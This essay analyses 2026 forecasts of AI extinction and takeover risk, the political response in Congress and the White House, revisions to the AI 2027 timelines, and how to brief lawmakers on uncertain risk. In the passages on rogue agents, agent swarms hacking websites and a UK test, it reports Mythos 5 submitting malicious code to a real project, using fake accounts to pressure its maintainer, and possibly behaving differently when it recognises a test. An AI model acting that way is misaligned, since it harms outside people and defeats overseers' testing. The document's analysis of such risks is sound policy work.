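In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research. Hubinger agreed that AI could kill everyone and wrote, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

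Two months later the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave a figure of "maybe 20%" for the following year, in a post quoted in Wennerberg's *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (2026). His figure covered a wider set of outcomes, in which misaligned AI would stop people from living normally because they were dead or enslaved, or because of side effects such as a major war.

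The table lists these alongside other estimates. Two articles report the estimates of Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation: *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) and *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (EconoTimes, 2026). Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, gave his own estimate in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). Bensinger and colleagues quote Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field.

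| Forecaster | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Ten years | More than 10 per cent |
| Shlegeris | Death, enslavement or severe disruption | One year | Perhaps 20 per cent |
| Christiano | AI takeover | One year | About 10 per cent |
| Christiano | AI takeover, if AI companies fail to take proactive steps | Three years | Near 50 per cent |
| Irving | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | None given | About 50 per cent |
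| Hinton | AI wipes out humanity | Twenty years | 10 per cent |

It makes no sense to average these figures, because they describe different events. Mowshowitz (2026) warns in *Quickly, There's No Time* that forecasters may mean a visible takeover, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, or everyone's death. A takeover might leave people alive, and a war might disrupt everyone's life without any takeover.

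Details of the forecasts soon get lost when others repeat them. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, credits the 20 per cent sentence to Christiano. Wennerberg had attributed it to Shlegeris five days earlier, so Wilkins probably confused the two. Wilkins also opens with a coin toss "over the next year or so", although the Christiano remark he quotes applied only if developers built AI as fast as they could. Wennerberg makes a similar slip when he imagines believing in a 10 to 50 per cent chance of extinction "next year", which neither Hubinger nor Shlegeris had predicted.

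All of these numbers are judgements. Hubinger said "personally", and his post gave no calculation. One way to reach such a number is to multiply the probabilities of each step in the argument. As an invented example, suppose someone is sure that models sometimes misbehave and sees a 50 per cent chance that later models will have aims that conflict with people's. They put the chance that people then fail to correct this at 50 per cent, and the chance that such a failure leads to extinction at 40 per cent. The product is 10 per cent. A colleague who puts the same three chances at 20, 20 and 25 per cent gets 1 per cent. Both sets of inputs seem reasonable to someone, and the three studies could not show which is closer to the truth.

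### Are such numbers too unreliable for policy?

Critics can point out that there is no record of similar events from which to calculate a frequency. Even one person's figures can vary widely. Hinton gave his 10 per cent as the figure he would use "if I were advising governments", but in April 2024 he said he actually thought the risk was over 50 per cent. The estimates also come from an unusual group, since people who think the danger is negligible are less likely to spend a career studying it.

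Waiting will not settle how large the risk is either. Suppose an official thinks the risk of human extinction from AI over the next decade is equally likely to be 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent. If humanity survives the decade, the official should lower the probability of the higher estimate only from 50 to about 47 per cent, because survival was likely under both estimates.

Large stakes can also make weak numbers look decisive. In the blog post *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers explains why he agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical research on AI safety. He writes that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 per cent, they would save more than eight million lives on average. The arithmetic is right for a world of just over eight billion people if the cut is 0.1 of a percentage point. But nobody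 can measure whether the institute reduces the risk by that much, by a thousandth of that amount, or at all. Gowers joined because he did not know how worried to be, which is a better reason than the calculation.

Officials cannot avoid judging how likely a harm is by refusing to put a number on it. Every policy has a threshold, the probability of harm above which it is worth its cost. If a safety rule costs $1 billion and would prevent a $1 trillion disaster, its threshold is 1 in 1,000. An official who rejects the rule because the risk is unknown acts as if the probability were below 1 in 1,000. The same reasoning applied to the swine flu vaccine in 1976.

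This reply is correct that a decision implies a limit on the probability, but it does not show that 10 per cent is a good estimate. It also assumes that the rule would work, which may be as uncertain as the danger. An official considering a cheap and probably effective measure, such as requiring companies to report serious incidents, may not need to choose between 1 and 50 per cent, since both could be well above the probability needed to justify it. The choice could matter a great deal for a long halt to AI development, which would cost far more. The forecasts are too unreliable to settle that choice by themselves, but enough people who know the systems make them that an official should not treat the probability as zero.

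### How this differs from nuclear winter

Nuclear winter researchers agree on much of the physics, including roughly what soot would do in the stratosphere. AI researchers have no comparable agreed model. They cannot calculate an AI system's aims from a description of its training, or the chance that people lose control from those aims. A 10 per cent estimate of the risk of extinction therefore has weaker support than the 1983 estimate of nuclear winter's cooling, although the 1983 estimate also depended on an assumed war scenario.

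AI researchers can experiment on the systems they are worried about, whereas nuclear winter researchers cannot burn a city to measure its smoke. Järviniemi and colleagues reran Mythos 5 from the same point 225 times and varied the information it had. They shared the transcripts of the incident with Anthropic, which published its own analysis, and with METR, an independent evaluator. The National Academies want similar comparisons for nuclear winter.

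These experiments involve present models, and applying the results to much more capable ones is a bigger leap than applying wildfire measurements to a burning city. Unlike smoke, an AI model may also behave differently when it is observed. The 60 per cent rate for Mythos 5 did not hold for Mythos 5.1, whereas a good measurement of the soot from a burning building would still be useful in twenty years.

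## How public AI warnings reached lawmakers and how forecasts were revised, 2023–2026

Campaigners and researchers warned for more than three years that AI might cause human extinction before Congress took much notice. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking companies to pause for at least six months the training of models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. None of the leading companies did. Later that year hundreds of researchers, executives and academics signed a one-sentence statement, which Lennard quotes in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026). It called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

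At a *New York Times* conference in December 2024, the columnist Kevin Roose said safety advocates had "a crying wolf problem", because companies kept releasing AI systems without any catastrophe. The charge is weak against the 2023 letters, since neither included a date for a disaster. Critics have also accused Geoffrey Hinton of crying wolf, but in 2023 he expected AI to become smarter than people within 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call that forecast wrong before 2043.

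The charge is fairer against some proposals for regulation. In 2023 the Future Society, a policy group, recommended strict controls on models trained with as few as 10^23 arithmetic operations, which it thought could pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned. Companies had already released models trained with more. The group had set its threshold too low, and a listener may not distinguish that from a failed prediction. A warning without a date cannot be proved wrong, but it gives officials no way to tell whether the danger is getting closer.

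### Jacob Coxon's resignation

The warning that stirred Congress came from Jacob Coxon, who announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He was 27 and had worked on pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. According to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026), he had been at Anthropic for only four months and gave up his shares in the company.

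Coxon's argument was mostly about how the companies behave. As Stanciuc summarises it, he said their safety research was inadequate for the pressure they were under, without calling it fake. He also said that researchers who saw the dangers kept working because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped, and he thought private companies should not be making this decision alone. An insider is well placed to judge the first two points, even after a few months.

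But the most widely repeated claim was Coxon's statement that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". This had support as a report of what some of them believe. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic called Coxon correct in a post that also gave his own estimate of more than 10 per cent, but his estimate covered the next ten years, whereas Coxon's decade had about four years left. Another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that extinction "could happen in the next few years". "Could" is compatible with almost any probability above zero, and none of these posts contained new evidence about the danger itself.

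The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reports that Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days. It credits him with bringing three senators together on one bill after years of failed efforts. They were Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who had recently lost a 99–1 vote on stopping states from regulating AI; Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat; and John Thune, the Republican majority leader.

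The dates do not support this account. Coxon may have hurried the senators, but he did not bring them together. In late July, about six weeks before the resignation, Thune said he had been working on the legislation "for quite a while", according to Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026). The senators still had not introduced a bill in September.

Reuters found that his warning drew a broader response from lawmakers than earlier warnings from AI company staff, including from some who seldom spoke about AI. Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for action. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted his existing bill to require a "kill switch" that a person could use to shut an AI system down.

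Coxon's post also coincided with other AI news. OpenAI had just called for mandatory national safety rules after some of its agents went rogue. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who wanted a vote on their bill for a federal programme to assess AI systems, cited swarms of agents that had hacked into public websites. In a letter quoted in Solender (2026), *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, they wrote that these incidents had removed "lingering doubts" about what agents could do to computer networks. This evidence doesn't show how much lawmakers would have done about the incidents if Coxon had stayed in his job.

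### Stalled bills and a voluntary accord

For a few days a law seemed close. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce their bill the following week. The negotiators were considering a "duty of care", which would require developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could have demanded proof that they were doing so, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws.

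The next day Gold reported that the negotiators were again disagreeing about how far to go. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, had publicly raised concerns. By the end of the month the talks had stopped. Cruz told Everett and Gold that the committee could not take up a bill until after the November election, and added, "I'm frustrated by that" (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

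House Speaker Mike Johnson and President Trump were less interested in a law. Johnson said Congress should "not smother American innovation". On 14 September Trump wrote that AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was "a HOAX".

Fifteen days later his administration announced an executive order and an accord on "super intelligence". In the accord, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes these promises as voluntary. The vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

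In October a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told the companies to report incidents. The deadlines it published in December give each company until the end of the year to form a team that monitors the safety of its models, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

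*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three new bills. All three would let a new regulator in the Commerce Department test advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The table shows where the main measures stood in early December.

| Measure | What it would do or does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order of June 2026 | Arranges voluntary government access to models before release | Issued three months before Coxon resigned |
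| White House accord | Commits six companies to controls, audits and board oversight | Signed in September, voluntary |
| Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune's bill | Creates a duty of care and lets the government block unsafe models | Talks stalled in September |
| SAFE AI Act | Puts government evaluators inside companies and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft from both parties |
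| MONITOR Act | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model | Introduced by a Democrat |
| FRONTIER Act | Requires evaluations but sets no binding federal safety standards | Revised by a Democrat |

Congress had passed none of these bills. Their chances may improve when Democrats take control in January, but most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only 18 months after it became law. Hashim and his colleagues, who favour strong regulation, still see progress because politicians who had said vaguely that something must be done now have legal text to debate.

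The result so far resembles the early response to nuclear winter, when Congress held hearings and paid for research but the Pentagon kept its strategy. The AI companies, however, have made promises that outsiders can check. It will be easy to see whether a company has an auditor on 1 January, but harder to judge the quality of the audit.

### Unsupported, or too convenient?

Not everyone who heard the warnings took them more seriously afterwards. Solender quotes an anonymous senior Democrat on a House or Senate committee who said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who arrive with extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. The lawmaker was objecting to how extreme the claim was, not to a change in forecast, and still wanted Congress to understand AI better and supported a special committee on it. One anonymous remark cannot show how common this view is, but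 it is a rare direct report of how an extreme warning affects a speaker's credibility with a lawmaker.

Campaigners sometimes made claims that were open to such criticism. On 16 September a coalition wrote to the Senate's leaders asking for binding safety standards and mandatory independent audits. In the letter, which the lobby group Americans for Responsible Innovation posted online (ARI, 2026), the coalition cited the summer's incidents and the whistleblowers, and concluded that it "should now be clear" that advanced AI presents catastrophic and "plausibly existential" risks.

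The incidents were good evidence that agents can break into real systems, but much weaker evidence about extinction, on which the whistleblowers had reported their beliefs. "Plausibly" is a fair word for a risk that nobody can measure, but "clear" is too strong. Hawley and Blumenthal stayed closer to the evidence when they wrote about damage to computer networks. Their argument for assessing AI systems would hold even if the fear of extinction proved groundless.

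Other critics think the warnings serve the companies' interests. Lennard notes that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX all called for a slowdown in the week after Coxon's post, while opposition was growing to data centres and to AI in schools. She argues that talk of extinction is a convenient way for executives to avoid the harms their products already cause, and that the same people stand to profit from both AI and AI safety.

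Trump was suspicious for nearly the opposite reason, asking when an industry's leaders had ever called for rules that could bankrupt them. Both views can be right about who benefits only if the executives expect the rules to be weak.

In October Politico obtained a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. AI companies could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Gold (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that the company, used to being seen as the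 careful one, was now on the defensive. Anthropic replied that it had been openly advocating the same policies since June.

The draft is a good reason to read a company's proposals sceptically, but not to dismiss Coxon, who lost money by speaking, or the researchers who echoed him at some risk to their employer. Talk of extinction did not push every present harm off the agenda either, since the bill Johnson planned to bring to the House floor the following week was about data centres. Lennard's objection applies best to executives who warn of a distant catastrophe when asked about a present one.

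### How a scenario's title became a prediction

While lawmakers argued over whether AI might kill people, forecasters were revising their estimates of when very capable AI would arrive. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published in April 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had written a blog post in 2021 about what AI would be like up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes that post as a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the years that followed. (The blog's author, Scott Alexander, helped to write *AI 2027*, so this is a friendly review.)

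*AI 2027* is a story in which AI systems automate programming, then AI research, and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. It has two endings, one in which people keep control and one in which AI kills nearly everyone in 2030.

The story's details were never likely to all come true. In it, AI systems come to pursue, as ends in themselves, things that are useful for almost any goal. Eli Lifland, another author, recalled in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the group had given this outcome a probability of "maybe 10% or 20%", because an AI system's exact goals are hard to predict. A story with five independent details, each 20 per cent likely, would have about a 1 in 3,000 chance of happening as written.

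AI 2027 contained predictions as well as assumptions. The authors say they filled it with "concrete, falsifiable predictions" and chose 2027 because they thought it the most likely single year. Their median forecasts were later. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, Kokotajlo said his median at publication was 2028 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. The blog post that launched the scenario was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", but people remembered the title, which mentioned only 2027.

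A forecaster's most likely year can be well before the median, the date that is equally likely to be too early or too late. Suppose someone gives 20 per cent to 2027, 15 per cent to 2028, 12 per cent to 2029, 10 per cent to 2030 and the rest to later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the total first passes 50 per cent. A reporter who compares last year's most likely year with this year's median will find a three-year delay even if the forecast hasn't changed.

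In December 2025, the group published a new model that put full coding automation about three years later than *AI 2027* had. In January 2026, a physician who had read it praised the group for changing its conclusions because it had a better model, even though no new data required it. Kokotajlo said the result clashed with his intuition, but he mostly went with the model.

Newspapers reported the change as a delay to the end of the world. The Guardian's headline said a leading expert had delayed his timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity". In January 2026, Inc magazine's *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* wrongly said Kokotajlo had predicted that the world would end in April 2027. He published the scenario in April 2025, and the deaths in its worse ending come in 2030. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* was more careful and quoted his remark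 that things were going "somewhat slower" than the scenario, but it wrongly called 2027 his central estimate.

The AI Futures Project responded in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that several newspapers had compared the year it previously considered most likely with its new model's median. Some had also mistaken the forecast on the group's website, which used Lifland's more cautious assumptions, for Kokotajlo's. The group admitted that it had not displayed its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently.

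The real part of the revision was still large, and it reduced some readers' trust in the forecasters. One reader who had relied on *AI 2027* wrote that moving from 2027 to 2031 was "such a drastic slowdown" that it made them trust the team's forecasting less, though this reader had also compared the scenario's year with a later median. The experiments on reversed projections suggest that giving a range from the start would have limited the loss of trust. The team's technical work did give a range, but most people had seen the forecast as a title with a single year in it.

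### The dates move earlier again

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario with events so far and found that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted a score of 85 per cent on a standard coding test by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted.

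The length of coding task that AI could complete was growing at 104 per cent of the pace in a typical run of the model the authors had meant to show. It was growing at only 66 per cent of the pace on the graph they published, but that graph contained an error.

The scenario's rapid advances begin 21 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, that progress would take about 32 months, delaying the start by about 11 months to late 2027. The authors put it nearer mid-2028 because they expected growth in computing power to slow. A later note raised the estimated pace from 65 to about 75 per cent, and in August they thought 70 to 90 per cent was about right.

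By April, Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland had moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They defined this milestone as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Much of the change came from estimates by METR, an independent evaluator, of how long a human expert would need for the tasks AI can complete. Kokotajlo now thought this length was doubling every 4 months rather than every 5.5. A new Anthropic model had also impressed him enough that he lowered his estimate of the task length required for an automated coder from three years to one.

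In August the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a method that readers can check by hand. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers at leading companies twice as fast, a gain of 1 times their unaided speed. He thought an automated coder would correspond to programmers working about 20 times as fast, a gain of 19, and that the gain was doubling every five months.

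log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 4.2 doublings, and 4.2 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, that gives a date of May 2028. If the gain doubled every eight months instead, the date would be mid-2029. The inputs were very uncertain. Anthropic's staff had said in April that AI made them about four times as fast, while METR had measured a gain of only 4 to 20 per cent in a study and warned that this figure was probably too low.

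The authors also published their ranges. Kokotajlo put an 80 per cent chance on an automated coder arriving between January 2027 and April 2030. Lifland's range ran from June 2027 to October 2070. His median of January 2030 would not, on its own, have shown how uncertain he was.

### METR's report and the November update

In an assessment published on 5 November, METR used internal data from Anthropic to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and guessed that AI's contribution to the research explained "perhaps ≈80%" of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

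Five days later the forecasters responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), calculating that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. (Raising 2 to the power of 0.8 gives about 1.7. The ends of METR's range, treated the same way, give about 1.2 and 2.4.) In August even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of such a large effect by November, so the forecast's ranges were too narrow on this point.

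All the authors now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. They defined this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029.

| Date | Forecaster | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
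| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | AI like that in the scenario | 2028 |
| April 2025 | Lifland | AI like that in the scenario | Early 2030s |
| January 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| January 2026 | Lifland | Automated coder | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| April 2026 | Lifland | Automated coder | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | November 2027 |
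| August 2026 | Halstead | Automated coder | January 2029 |
| August 2026 | Lifland | Automated coder | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | Around the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | All the authors | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

The milestones differ, so the rows are not all comparable. Replacing researchers is harder than replacing programmers. Between August and November, Kokotajlo moved his date for a superhuman researcher about a year earlier, but comparing his August date for an automated coder with his November date for the researcher would show almost no change.

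Other forecasters used different milestones. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a researcher's note from February 2026, used deliberately conservative assumptions and gave a median date of late 2032 for automating more than 99 per cent of AI research. A forecaster at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had given only about a 6 per cent chance to Anthropic's prediction of extremely powerful AI by early 2027. The same forecaster later raised the probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15 per cent to just under 30, in Redwood's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. The two estimates are compatible, since a forecaster can doubt a date in 2027 and still expect the change soon afterwards.

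Wiblin (2026), who hosts a podcast on the subject, described how forecasts shortened in early 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and then lengthened in the second half of the year. The following January, some people wrote off the AI Futures Project because its dates had slipped. By April the forecasters had reversed most of that lengthening, and METR's estimate implied an AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the original scenario.

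The November forecast could still be wrong. It relies more on METR's report than on any other evidence, and METR studied only one company. The broader comparison in August had found the world still somewhat behind the scenario. The authors warned that they had written quickly and might have made errors, though they thought these were unlikely to change the conclusion. Their simpler methods gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Yet they subtitled the update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", which again gives readers a year without a probability.

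### A date for AI is not a date for harm

None of the medians in the table is a forecast of when people will die. The January headlines about a delay to humanity's destruction referred to a model of when AI would take over programming. Whether someone expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 or in 2045, they could think people will control it or that it will be lethal.

The two questions are connected because more time could let researchers find better alignment methods, but a change in the date is not evidence about whether those methods will work. In the November update, the authors say companies are "not on track" to align a superhuman researcher and call for an industry-wide pause. The first statement is a judgement that their timelines model cannot test, and the second is advocacy, although Kokotajlo had earlier described the group as primarily a research organisation. The group's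 forecasts may well be sound, but a lawmaker should ask for separate evidence on each point.

Unlike the letters of 2023, the forecast for 2027 has a deadline. Outsiders may still struggle to judge whether it came true, because the milestone depends on what a company would prefer to do with its staff, and most of the evidence about Anthropic's progress is secret. The forecast is also conditional on companies not slowing down, so it will not have failed if they slow down first.

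## How to present an uncertain alignment risk to policymakers

The AI Futures Project moved its dates for powerful AI earlier three times in 2026. A senator who based a speech on the January forecast would have had to explain a new one by April. People who brief lawmakers can write a briefing so that a change in one number doesn't discredit the rest.

### What the briefing needs

A briefing should label each claim as a measurement, an inference or a judgement. The health secretary's 1976 letter on swine flu had no such labels and presented a scenario as "projections".

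Some AI campaigners present judgements in a similar way. *Cheat Sheet* (Torres, 2026), a reference card for people meeting American legislators, lists a "10-25% chance of civilizational catastrophe" under "key stats" and attributes it to Anthropic's chief executive. The attribution helps, but the figure appears between a poll result and a count of signatures, which makes it look like a measurement. Torres also says the advice comes from more than 140 "congressional briefings", although they took place in Britain. The mistake is harmless, but it shows how easily details change when a second person repeats them.

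An estimate should also come with a range and its conditions. The ozone panel's 1976 range contained every later Academy figure, and the trust experiments suggest that giving a range does little to reduce trust in the speaker. The conditions belong in the same sentence as the number, because otherwise people may repeat the number without them, as a journalist did with Christiano's near-even odds of an AI takeover.

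The only range available for extinction risk is a spread of opinion, and the briefing should say so. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median of the 1,321 answers was 5 per cent, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2 per cent. Lawmakers need both figures, because an advocate could quote only the mean and a sceptic only the median. Quoting only famous forecasters would be worse. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?*, partly because "a few powerful voices" dominate the public debate.

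The briefing should state in advance what evidence would raise or lower the estimate. Swine flu officials never did this, and Du Pont's promise to act on "reputable evidence" about CFCs was too vague to hold the company to. For AI, the estimate might rise if agents in ordinary use kept pursuing an aim nobody had given them, from one task to the next. It might fall if several generations of models behaved equally well whether or not they could tell they were being tested.

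Whoever writes the briefing should disclose their interests, including funding, shares and any policy they already campaign for. Monsanto's undisclosed role in the glyphosate review damaged the review's credibility, even though its conclusion may be right.

The person who estimates a risk should not also be the one who asks policymakers to act on it. The CDC did both in 1976, which made it hard for the agency to express doubt. Even a small campaign group can ask an outside researcher to write the assessment before it chooses a policy. Schneider, who helped to lower the nuclear winter estimate, wanted scientists to tell audiences that "what can happen" and "what are the odds" are scientific questions, while "what to do" is a choice about values.

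A correction should be as prominent as the original claim. Newspapers misreported the AI Futures Project's revision partly because the group had not displayed its old medians prominently. If a briefing's title included a number, the correction's title should give the new number, and everyone who received the briefing should get the correction.

### Matching the request to the evidence

Whether a revision matters depends on what the briefing asked for. Suppose a policy costs C and would remove a share r of a loss L. If the probability of the loss is p, the policy's expected benefit is p × r × L. The policy is worth its cost when that benefit is greater than C, which means when

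p > C ÷ (r × L)

The right-hand side is the threshold probability. The table contains worked examples for two invented policies against an AI disaster that would cost $10 trillion, less than a tenth of the world economy's annual output.

| | Incident reports and outside testing | Strict limits on development |
|---|---|---|
| Cost (C) | $1 billion | $50 billion |
| Share of the loss removed (r) | 1 per cent | 10 per cent |
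| Loss avoided if the disaster would have happened (r × L) | $100 billion | $1 trillion |
| Threshold probability | 1 per cent | 5 per cent |
| Expected net benefit if p is 10 per cent | $9 billion | $50 billion |
| Expected net benefit if p is 3 per cent | $2 billion | −$20 billion |

If the probability is 10 per cent, testing and strict limits are both worth their cost, and the limits, though more expensive, are much better value. If researchers then revise the probability to 3 per cent, only testing is still worth its cost. A lawmaker who voted for testing can defend that vote without defending the old estimate, but one who voted for strict limits has to dispute the revision or admit that the limits are no longer justified.

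Asking for less can be a mistake, since choosing the cheap policy at a probability of 10 per cent gives up $41 billion of expected benefit. It is better to ask for the cheap policy now and state the probability at which the expensive one would become worthwhile. The Montreal Protocol worked in roughly this way, starting with modest cuts and a procedure for tightening them.

The formula can also show that a disagreement over the estimate doesn't affect the decision. If the evidence supports a range of 2 to 20 per cent, the cheap policy is justified at both ends, and policymakers can vote on it without first agreeing on a number.

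The share of the loss that a policy would remove deserves as much scrutiny as the probability. If testing removed only 0.1 per cent of the loss instead of 1 per cent, its threshold would rise to 10 per cent, and the revision to 3 per cent would overturn that policy too. At a probability of 3 per cent, testing has to remove at least a third of 1 per cent of the loss to pay for itself. Nobody has measured this share for any AI rule, so a briefing should present it as a judgement. The share could even be negative if limits in one country let a less careful developer elsewhere take the lead, and a higher probability of disaster would then weaken the case for the limits.

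Extinction causes a different problem. American agencies value preventing one death at somewhat more than $10 million. At $10 million each, eight billion lives come to $80,000 trillion, which lowers the threshold for the expensive policy from 5 per cent to about 1 in 160,000. Revising the probability from 10 to 3 per cent would then not change the decision. If the loss is infinite, the formula justifies any policy with the slightest chance of helping, including opposite ones, such as halting AI development and racing to build a safe system first.

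Bengio argues in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that with such high stakes, we should want very strong evidence before concluding that there is nothing to worry about. That is a good answer to someone who proposes doing nothing, but it doesn't help an official choose between two costly policies that might each fail.

The formula also compares acting now with never acting, but officials can usually act later. Waiting a year for a better estimate is sensible if the policy will still be available on the same terms, but a mistake if the chance to act will be gone by then, for instance because a company has already published a dangerous model's weights and can't recall them. A briefing that argues for acting urgently should therefore say which option will disappear and roughly when.

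### An overstated paragraph, rewritten

The following paragraph is invented, but each of its claims resembles something that campaigners or journalists said in 2026.

> AI has begun attacking people. This summer a leading model broke out of its test, planted malicious code in a real software project and invented fake people to get its way. Experts now put the chance that AI will kill or enslave us within a year at 20 per cent, and nobody knows how to stop it. Congress must ban superintelligence before it is too late.

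A sound briefing could use much of the same material.

> In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested AI agents on a simulated network, with open internet access and some safety filters off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The institute says no real-world harm resulted. We infer that developers cannot yet rely on such agents to stay within the limits of a task, though our evidence comes from one kind of exercise. Later models did better, possibly because they recognised signs of a test. More capable systems might come to hold lasting aims that conflict with ours, but these tests did not show that. In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher judged the chance that AI will cause human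 extinction or similarly severe disempowerment to be 5 per cent, with no time limit. The average answer was 16 per cent. Some experts consider such outcomes implausible, and no agreed model yields a figure. We ask you to require developers to report serious incidents and give independent testers access. If this costs $1 billion and would prevent 1 per cent of the damage from a $10 trillion disaster, it is worthwhile when the chance of that disaster exceeds 1 per cent. These figures are our own rough guesses. We are not asking for a ban on the basis of this evidence. We would think the danger greater if agents in ordinary use repeatedly pursued aims that nobody had given them, and smaller if new models behaved well in tests they could not recognise. We will review this page on 1 June 2027 and send any correction to everyone who received it. We campaign for AI regulation and accept no money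 from AI companies. A university researcher who had no say in our request wrote everything that comes before it.

The new version keeps the malicious code, the fake accounts and the possibility of extinction. It omits the claim that the agents broke out, because the institute had given them internet access. It also omits the 20 per cent figure, because that was one researcher's tentative estimate for a wider set of outcomes. If a new survey replaces the one from 2023, the group will have to rewrite one paragraph but won't have to change its request.

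The rewrite is also several times longer, so a lawmaker with one minute should get the measurement and the request. The rest can go on the same page for the staff.

### Honest and effective

Many campaigners would say that a lawmaker will remember the first version and skip the second. Schneider called this conflict between being honest and being effective the "double ethical bind".

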